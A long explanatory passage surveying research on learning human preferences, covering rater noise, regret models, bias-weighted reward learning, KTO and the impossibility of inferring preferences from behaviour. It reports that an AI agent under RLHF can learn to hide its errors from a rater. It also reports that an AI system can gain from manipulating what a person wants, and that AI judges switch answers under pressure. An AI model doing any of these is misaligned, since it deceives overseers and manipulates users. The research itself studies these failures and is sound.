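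This is good evidence that people are not firmly committed to such choices, but weaker evidence that the recorded labels are wrong, because an ordinary platform records the original choice without swapping it. The explanation page also didn't show the answers side by side, so participants had to remember a text they had read once. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses, which is a more direct sign that the labels are unstable.

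Wu then swapped labels in the same dataset at random and trained two small reward models on it. Swapping 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The share of pairs that the models ranked correctly changed much less, so a developer who checked only that share could miss the problem. Random swaps move every choice probability towards one half, which mainly shrinks the rewards without changing their order. Errors on close pairs did far more harm. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps removed almost all of the useful signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest gaps preserved most of it.

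With half the labels swapped, the labels contained no information, yet the reward model trained on them still tended to score longer answers higher. A reward model's preference for length therefore does not prove that the raters had one. Wu used this model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels scored these picks no higher than random ones, but the first model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

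### Summed reward and regret

When raters compare parts of a longer task, a developer also has to decide what the raters are comparing. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. In clip A, the van drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the destination.

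If raters add up the rewards within each clip, as the most common model assumes, clip A scores −3 + 2 = −1 and clip B scores −3, so at β = 1 the model predicts that 88% of raters choose A. The newer model, which scores actions by how far they fall short of the best one, comes from Knox and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that people compare regret:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

V and Q are the values from the Bellman equation. At the start, the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. That total is still possible after clip B, so clip B's regret is 0. Clip A leaves the van eight moves from its destination, which lowers the best possible total to −1 + 42 = 41, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of raters choose B. If they do, an observer that sums rewards could conclude that the raters dislike coins.

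Knox and colleagues found that regret fitted people's choices better and led to more accurate reward functions. For a single answer to a single prompt, the two models agree. The best possible value is the same for both answers and cancels out:

regret(B) − regret(A) = r(A) − r(B)

They can disagree about long conversations and about AI agents that take many steps, where a rater may see only part of the work.

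In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the raters to fit the model. They taught volunteers the scoring rules of a game much like the van example, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. Some volunteers saw each route's summed reward or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these scores, then rated routes in the same game or a new one. For another group, the researchers changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for summed reward) or reflected better decision-making (for regret).

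| Change | Target | Volunteers (changed / control) | Choices closer to target | Better learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
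| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved reward learning, but one of their results contradicts this. Volunteers trained to sum rewards did so reliably, yet the reward functions learned from their choices were worse than those learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from sums. Raters can therefore follow the assumed model closely and still give less useful data.

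Developers cannot display the score in practice, since they would not need raters if they knew it. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one question was meant to make volunteers consider how well each path turned out, but it moved them significantly towards regret instead. The groups were mostly small, and the researchers judged the improvement in learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. The volunteers also worked towards a goal that the researchers had given them. Similar training might teach raters of language models to compare the right quantity, but it would not make them notice an error such as a wrong dose.

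### Answers that look good

A rater can reason well and still reward bad work if she sees only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can install a program normally, install it with error messages hidden, or skip it. In an example with invented numbers, a success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. Half of all attempts fail. Skipping and hidden failures both leave the log blank, and the rater thinks a blank log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, so she values it at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

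| Agent's choice | Real value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors hidden | ½ × 6 − ½ × 6 = 0 | ½ × 6 − ½ × 1.2 = 2.4 |
| Skip | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF rewards the agent for hiding its errors. If the human evaluator thought a blank log meant a failure more than two-thirds of the time, she would rate the normal installation highest. But too much suspicion can teach the agent to write unnecessary reports. Suppose an installation always succeeds silently and is worth 6, but the agent can add a long report that she would rather not read, lowering the value to 5. If she thinks silence means success only half the time, she values silence at 3, and the agent learns to write the report.

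Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors deceptive inflation and the needless report overjustification. They prove that when the best-looking policy differs from the best one, at least one of these must occur, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. The proof starts from an identity that holds for any policy, on average:

apparent value = real value + overestimate − underestimate

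The policy that looks best to the rater has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower real value. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy. Greater overestimation is called deceptive inflation, and giving up real value to reduce underestimation is called overjustification. The argument holds whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

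RLHF can work better if the developer knows what the rater believes when she sees each log and the reward model takes those beliefs into account. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF always chose the wrong action, while the adjusted version chose the best one in three, although Lang and colleagues credit one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so the developer could not tell from the rater's choices whether she minded the hiding. The simulations also assumed exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. When her choices leave no ambiguity about her preferences, small errors in that knowledge cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

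### Differences that raters don't notice

Even with everything on the screen, a rater may miss what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives each comparison its own β, which is lower when the difference is harder to see:

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = η + β · Δ

Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find if she considered the answers fully, and η is a tendency to pick one answer regardless of its quality, perhaps because of its position or layout. An even split could mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. Even with unlimited labels, a developer could learn only the total on the right-hand side, and so could not distinguish these cases. Even when β is known, a developer needs about four times as many labels to find out which of two similar answers is better if inattention halves β.

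Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when the majority judges every pair correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | True difference | Share choosing the better answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| A with C | 2 | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| B with C | 1 | 62.2% | 0.5 |

If raters see each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B gets a higher reward than A because raters can easily see that B is better than C.

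Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 32 models from the time of GPT-4. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was circular, meaning that no set of scores could produce it, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. That is statistically significant but small, and pooling votes from people with different tastes, or on different prompts, could have caused it.

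Response times might help developers find the hard comparisons. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But a rater who doesn't notice a wrong dose may answer as quickly as one who recognizes a correct dose, and the bar experiment didn't test for that.

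### Lowering β for suspicious choices

The bias detector that Horter and colleagues used to adjust β is a language model acting as a judge. It estimates D, the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality coefficient for that choice is then

β = σ(k · (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger set of questions, with k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

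A short calculation explains how this can reverse a majority. Suppose three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the sound one. Let d be the sound answer's lead in reward, β₁ the coefficient for the sound label and β₂ the coefficient for each biased label. The reward model maximises

L(d) = ln σ(β₁ · d) + 3 · ln σ(−β₂ · d)

At d = 0 the slope of L is (β₁ − 3β₂)/2. L has a single peak, so the sound answer ends up ahead if β₁ is more than three times β₂.

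The judge therefore has to assess the rater's chosen answer as well as whether the question invites bias. When Horter and colleagues gave both possible choices on a question the same β, accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. When β depended only on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%. The adjusted formula works as a way of weighting evidence, but it no longer describes how people choose, because the probabilities it gives to the two possible choices need not add up to 1.

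On the larger set, which covers 29 biases, the language model was right 42.4% of the time before training. Horter and colleagues varied the proportion of biased labels.

| Sound to biased labels | Accuracy, fixed β = 1 | Accuracy, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second language model, trained with the adjusted β, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. Accuracy on an unrelated test of truthfulness did not change significantly. On the smaller set, the gain over the untrained model was 8.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance because there were so few test questions.

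The tests used simulated labels, and every question had a known best answer, but much of what real raters judge, such as tone or tact, has none. The judge's scores also needed correcting on the larger set, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the scores were backwards, and reversed them.

The gains depended heavily on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted β improved accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four types it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most 1 point. Training on those biased labels probably made the model much worse on these questions.

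After the corrections, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. A developer could have discarded the simulated labels, trained on the judge's choices and perhaps done better than 67.6%. The method would be more useful if human labels contained information that the judge lacked. However, every question in this test had the same mixture of labels, so the test could not show whether the method preserves such information.

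### Building a bias into the objective

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a known bias instead of trying to remove it. As Lambert notes, it can learn from single answers that people have marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its objective adapts prospect theory's value function:

value of a good answer = w₁ · σ(r − z)

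value of a bad answer = w₂ · σ(z − r)

Here r measures how much more likely the language model is to give the answer than it was before training, and z is a reference point based on the average change. Training raises the total value by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The curve flattens in both directions. Developers can use the weights w₁ and w₂ to count bad answers more heavily than good ones, much as people count losses more heavily than gains.

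KTO treats the way people value gains and losses as part of what the language model should satisfy, while Horter and colleagues treat bias as a distortion of what raters really want. KTO's value curve does not correct the labels, so if users give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer because it sounds confident, KTO trains the model to produce more answers like it. People also may not value text the way they value gambles.

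### How much training still uses human comparisons

Developers still pay for human comparisons, but outsiders don't know how much the newest models depend on them rather than on AI comparisons. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce much of the data for popular models, and that even a small contract can cost about 500,000 dollars. Teams without that budget often use AI judges. For mathematics and some kinds of instructions, developers can create comparisons automatically by checking which answer is correct, which avoids raters' biases. As of 2026, no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much of the raters' bias reaches a finished model.

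AI judges have weaknesses too. Wu asked 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to choose between answers, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other answer. Nine of them accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time. But one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 51.7% of the time when it could not refer to its earlier reasoning. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to switch, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Judges in automated training would not normally face this pressure, so the last figure matters more where people discuss ratings with an AI assistant.

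## Whether behaviour alone can separate bias from preference

Without an added assumption, the ratings that Shejole and colleagues analysed cannot show whether the workers are honest or saboteurs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Even an observer that knows what a person would do in every possible situation can infer nothing about what she wants without assuming something about how her wants produce her behaviour. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, which usually helps when many theories fit the same data, does not help here.

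### One donut and three explanations

The argument starts from the premise that behaviour has two causes, neither of which an observer can see. One is the person's reward function R. The other is her planner p, which turns it into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only a person's behaviour, the policy π, and any pair of a planner p and a reward function R that produces π is a possible explanation. If a woman eats a donut when she could have gone to a vegetarian café, she may have preferred the donut, or she may have preferred the café and chosen the donut because of a bias.

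| How she chooses | What she wants | How an assistant should help |
|---|---|---|
| She takes what she values most | She prefers donuts | Bring her donuts |
| She gives in to whatever is closest | She prefers vegetables | Take her home by another street |
| She takes what she values least | She hates donuts | Keep donuts away from her and overrule her choices |

Watching her on other days can rule out a particular planner. If she walks past a nearer donut shop to reach the café, for instance, she doesn't always give in to whatever is closest. But another planner can take its place, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. With that planner, she would behave the same way whether she loved donuts, hated them or only wanted to collect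 stamps.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows a person's whole policy from the start, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer can already predict her perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching her, yet every reward function is still possible.

An observer that knows the planner is much better off. If a person plans well apart from random error, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour only if

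R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ assigns any number to each state and E[Φ(s′)] is the expected number for the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no amount of data removes this ambiguity. But it is only the potential shaping behind Skalse and Abate's loan example, which does not change the best policy in the same environment. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a convention to pick one reward function from each such set. A convention can't solve the problem of an unknown planner, because there the possible reward functions recommend opposite things.

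### Three explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any person whatsoever. They call these pairs degenerate.

- (p_π, 0): the planner p_π produces the policy π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero for everything.
- (p_g, R_π): the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. R_π gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.
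- (−p_g, −R_π): the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever the person does has a reward of −1.

The minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Reversing both parts therefore changes nothing:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour can be matched by another that fits the same behaviour equally well, in which she wants the opposite and chooses actions that work against her goals.

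Under the first degenerate pair, the smoker wants nothing and acts out of habit, so an assistant could do anything to him without going against his preferences. Under the second, he wants to do exactly what he does, so the assistant should let him keep smoking. Under the third, he would rather do anything other than what he does, so the assistant should stop him from smoking, but also from eating and from looking both ways before he crosses the road.

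### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant cannot fall back on a safe policy that does reasonably well whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann support this with a 2017 result from Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. For any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

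This follows from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose the best policy under R is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. If the assistant's policy is worth x under R, it loses 10 − x if R is correct. If −R is correct, the policy worth 0 under R becomes the best one, and the assistant loses x. The two losses add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. Applying the same argument to the reward function with the widest gap between best and worst policies shows that the assistant's worst-case loss is at least half that gap.

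An assistant can ignore this worst case if it has good reason to think −R is very unlikely. But that reason can't come from the person's behaviour, because both explanations fit the behaviour equally well.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An observer can then give shorter explanations a higher prior probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit of program length.

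Favouring simpler pairs does not rule out the degenerate ones, because they are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. A program that contains a compatible pair can produce the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code are enough to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. R_π, for instance, only has to check whether an action is the one the policy gives.

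Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for a woman's policy is a million bits long, that applying a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits, and that turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes 300 bits. Every compatible pair must then be at least 999,900 bits long, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,300, so they are at most 400 bits longer than the simplest possible explanation.

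Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible pair adds hardly any complexity, because it takes only two extra minus signs. If the planner maximises reward, a programmer can replace "max" with "min" and flip the sign of each reward, which may not lengthen the program at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair also has to settle questions on which people disagree, such as which choices are rational in certain gambles, so it contains information that is not in the behaviour. Finally, many people have looked for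 a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If people's brains do work out plans from something like a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain a sensible pair, which would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. The proofs also treat two pairs as comparable if their lengths differ by less than some constant, but under a prior that halves with every bit, a gap of only 20 bits makes one pair about a million times as probable as the other. The proofs therefore leave open whether the sensible pair is more probable than its mirror image, and show only that the general idea of simplicity doesn't guarantee that it is.

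Two assistants that divide the same behaviour differently into bias and preference will work towards different goals. Physicists face a similar choice when they divide what happens into laws and initial conditions, and someone could put everything into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty. Nobody concludes from this that Occam's razor fails in physics, because two physicists who divide the same events differently still predict the same events. The argument about behaviour therefore doesn't prove too much, as one might object.

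### Whether another measure of simplicity would help

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The theorem would be false in a language where the single character "0" stood for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can convert between the pairs.

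The objection is correct but doesn't help an observer, because a programmer would have to know which explanation is sensible before designing a language in which that explanation is short.

Other measures of complexity also count how long a program runs. They seem to penalise the greedy planner, which must run the whole policy once for every available action to find the one with a reward of 1, but not the planner that ignores rewards, which runs the policy only once and so is as fast as the person's own policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because one degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but would still allow hybrids that use one degenerate pair in some situations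 and another in the rest.

### Ordinary explanations are ambiguous too

Common sense might rule out strange planners, such as a perverse one under which people always do what they least want. In a discussion of Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich. The perverse planner would imply that the reader had wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but he worried that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that a few obvious tests won't eliminate them all.

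Another reader suggested requiring a simple reward function and a planner that pursues it effectively, but added that this tends to find goals that are only means to an end. For example, people pursue money quite effectively, and a desire for money is simpler to describe than everything they would spend it on. The requirement can also go badly wrong, because an observer that assumes people plan effectively will infer that they want the future their actions are leading to, even if nobody wants it.

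Perverse planners, such as a woman who hates donuts but eats them, are not serious candidates. But an assistant still has to decide whether the woman loves donuts or is giving in to temptation.

In Armstrong's main example, an agent keeps pressing button 0 until someone presses a switch, then keeps pressing button 1 until someone presses the switch again. The observer knows the agent's complete program, but it fits at least three plausible accounts of what the agent wants. The agent might like button 0, and the switch could override its wishes, as forced brain surgery might. It might like button 1, and the switch could free it, much as someone might escape an annoying social obligation. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys. One reader proposed asking whether the switch harms the agent's evolutionary fitness. That would give an answer, but only by assuming that a creature wants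 whatever increases its fitness, which would imply that using contraception is a mistake.

If a man buys something after seeing a manipulative advert, the advert may have changed what he wants or only overridden it. This ambiguity becomes dangerous when an AI system can do the manipulating. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system may have a reason to manipulate him even if it assigns a low probability to the new wants counting as his real preferences. Suppose serving his present wants is worth 1, while making him want something very easy to supply is worth 100 if the new want counts and nothing if it doesn't. If the system gives a 2% probability to the new want counting, manipulation has an expected value of 2, so the system chooses it.

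### Asking people and looking inside their heads

Asking the woman what she wants would not settle the question, because her policy already includes everything she would say in reply, so her answers are more behaviour to interpret. If she says she wishes she had gone to the café, all three explanations still fit. The tempted woman is telling the truth. The donut lover may enjoy sounding health-conscious. The woman who always does what she least wants hates donuts, and she says this because she least wants to reveal it.

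If the observer assumes that people mean what they say, her remark is strong evidence of temptation. That assumption is often good, but it needs exceptions, such as for guests who praise their host's cooking. People can also be sincere and wrong. Most participants in Wu's experiment defended answers they had rejected minutes earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

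Information about how the brain works might help more, because two people can behave identically for different internal reasons. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds three kings and two tens. Only four tens could beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, believe from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but she acts rationally in both.

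If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the matter. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and bets if it is below one half. This works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and brains have no labels. A neuroscientist would need further assumptions to decide that some pattern of activity represents Alice's chance of winning rather than Bob's.

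### What people assume about one another

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Almost everyone would call it a mistake to pay more for a box of chocolates because of the digits in a social security number. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

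The shared assumptions could give an AI system what it needs, but people only partly agree on them. Evans and colleagues checked their program's inferences about the donut shop against human judgements. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI system that learned its assumptions from human judgements would therefore have to choose whose judgements to use, and from what point in time.

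The judgements also serve more than one purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we treat people and some machines as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict what they will do. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes this from attributing preferences to people so that we can satisfy those preferences. Attributing a preference to someone may help us predict their behaviour without showing us how to help them.

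### Accurate predictions and wrong preferences

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He argued that even this simplified problem remains wide open.

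His reason is that accuracy is the wrong target, because a perfect copy of a person repeats her mistakes. To do better than her, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. The model of her errors is therefore "the main affair", and predictive accuracy can't show whether it is right. Asking what the human brain optimises isn't much help, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

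Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Later work supports him. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a 2024 project that they believe is the largest published real-world use of IRL. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Few drivers hate the route they choose every day, so a simple model of their errors is good enough. Christiano doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

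Steinhardt and Evans add that a wrong account of what someone wants can predict their behaviour better than a nearly correct one. Suppose a man does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which he enjoys boring tasks predicts his behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A second model includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it. If the second model makes two wrong predictions, a developer who selects models by accuracy would keep the first.

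A change in the situation would expose that mistake. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the man will take it, and the first observer will wrongly expect him to carry on with the boring task. But such tests do not always work. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker called Bob who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in many imagined situations, but Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments.

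Because people know something about addiction, they doubt that Bob values smoking. Steinhardt and Evans think this kind of insight is hard to turn into a formal assumption. One suggestion they mention is to rely on the choices people make after long reflection or expert advice. This reduces the problem to predicting one kind of behaviour, but the idea that these choices reveal what someone really wants is a normative assumption too.

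### What uncertain decisions reveal

With modest assumptions, an observer can sometimes infer preferences precisely, even from someone who makes systematic mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider people who have to choose between two actions without knowing which is correct. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one costs c, and failing to treat someone who is costs 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected costs are

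treat: (1 − q) · c

don't treat: q · (1 − c)

Treating is the better choice whenever the patient's risk, q, is above c, so we can infer the doctor's preferences directly from her threshold. If she treats everyone whose risk is above 20%, c is 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

If every patient either obviously had a heart attack or obviously didn't, all doctors would make the same decisions, and c could be anything. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can identify c in that case, however many decisions it observes. When there is uncertainty, the observer needs about

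ln(2/δ) / (D · ε)

decisions to find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ. D measures how common cases near the threshold are. If all levels of risk are equally common, D is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes about 740.

The method also works for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and never at the patient's heart tracing. She may treat a patient whose real risk is 5% and send home another whose real risk is 50%. No single threshold on real risk can explain both decisions. But if the risks based on blood pressure and heart rate alone are 30% and 10%, a threshold of 20% fits both. An observer that knows what she ignores can recalculate the risks and find c as before. An observer that doesn't know can often work it out by looking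 for a set of evidence for which a single threshold explains her decisions. Working it out requires an extra technical condition and more data. Under the method's guarantee, halving the error in c can then take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones and follows the best rule she can form from the evidence she uses. Their result doesn't refute the impossibility theorem, because a doctor who wanted her patients to suffer, and who always chose the worst rule for that purpose, would treat exactly the same people. But most of us would happily assume that a doctor isn't like that, and this assumption makes it possible to estimate precisely how she weighs two kinds of mistake.

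The method also assumes that the doctor weighs outcomes by their real probabilities, and Laidlaw and Russell leave other cases to future work. If she doesn't, the error could be large. A doctor with a c of 0.2 who distorts probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses will treat everyone with a risk above about 12%. The observer would conclude that she considers a missed heart attack about 7.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she really considers it four times as bad.

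### Narrower aims and stronger assumptions

Recent work has made progress by seeking less exact answers or making stronger assumptions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's strategy. It looks for any reward function that leads to approximately the same responses, rather than the player's exact reward function. This may be enough to predict an opponent who plays well, but not to help the smoker.

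Economists face a similar problem in separating beliefs from preferences. Rawat and Rust conclude that an observer can do this only if it already knows or can in some way restrict one of the two.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. Like Reddy and colleagues' work on false beliefs, it learns from tasks with known reward functions before turning to tasks with unknown ones, but it covers planning in general. The method doesn't need to assume how people plan, only that they plan the same way in both kinds of task. For example, an observer who had learned how a smoker plans only from his excellent chess games would misread his smoking.

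## Learning people's biases from data

Writing a bias into a human model by hand requires knowing which bias to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call her mistake the planning fallacy. An observer that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant that relied on this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

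Shah and colleagues asked whether a system could learn the whole planner from behaviour, so that nobody had to specify the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone is not enough, so Shah and colleagues looked for modest extra assumptions that might make it possible.

### A neural network as the planner

A planner takes a task and a reward function and returns a policy. Shah and colleagues put a neural network in its place:

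f(w, R; θ) = π

Here w is the task (its states, actions and transitions), R is the reward function, π is the policy, and θ stands for the adjustable weights of a value iteration network. This network repeats an approximate Bellman calculation ten times. Depending on its weights, it can plan well or make systematic mistakes, as a biased person does.

If a computer has a person's rewards R, it can learn how she plans by adjusting θ until the network's policies match hers. If it has the right θ, it can instead infer what she wants by adjusting R until the policies match.

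The impossibility theorem applies if a system starts from random guesses about how a person plans and what she wants, then adjusts both at once. Shah and colleagues therefore first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, which excludes explanations that need a new planner for every task. It doesn't exclude the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she appears to want and plans to get as little of it as possible, so each version of their method adds another assumption.

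- One version assumes that somebody already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. The network learns her planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the computer then infers her rewards in 1,000 others.
- The other version assumes that she is close to rational. The network first learns to copy 7,000 simulated policies of a perfect planner. Starting from there, the computer adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of her own policies.

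The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One simulated person planned perfectly. The other five were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, someone who looked only a few steps ahead, someone overconfident that the most likely outcome would happen, and someone underconfident about it. Six more simulated people planned in the same ways but also made random errors. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the most it could earn.

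| Model of the person | Without random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned, starting near rationality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect choice | 96 | 48 | 72 |

On average, both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption. But for people who made no random errors, the learned planners did no better than assuming perfect choice, even though five of the six were biased. Most of the advantage came from people who did make random errors, and assuming noisy rationality already handles many of those errors.

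The clearest evidence that the network learned a bias comes from the two hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. With some rewards known, the learned planner scored 98.5 for the naive discounter and 98.8 for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 when noisy rationality was assumed. Without known rewards, it scored 75.8 and 77.0, about the same as assuming noisy rationality. So the method corrected for this bias only when it was given the person's rewards in thousands of other tasks.

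Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because of the results in the last row of the table. An exact planner solves the Bellman equation, while the network only approximates the solution. For the person who planned perfectly, the exact planner scored 98.1 and the learned planners scored 86.9 and 88.5. The exact planner also did better for all five biased people who made no random errors, although it assumed they had no bias. The network's ten rounds of calculation may be too few to plan a long route across such a grid.

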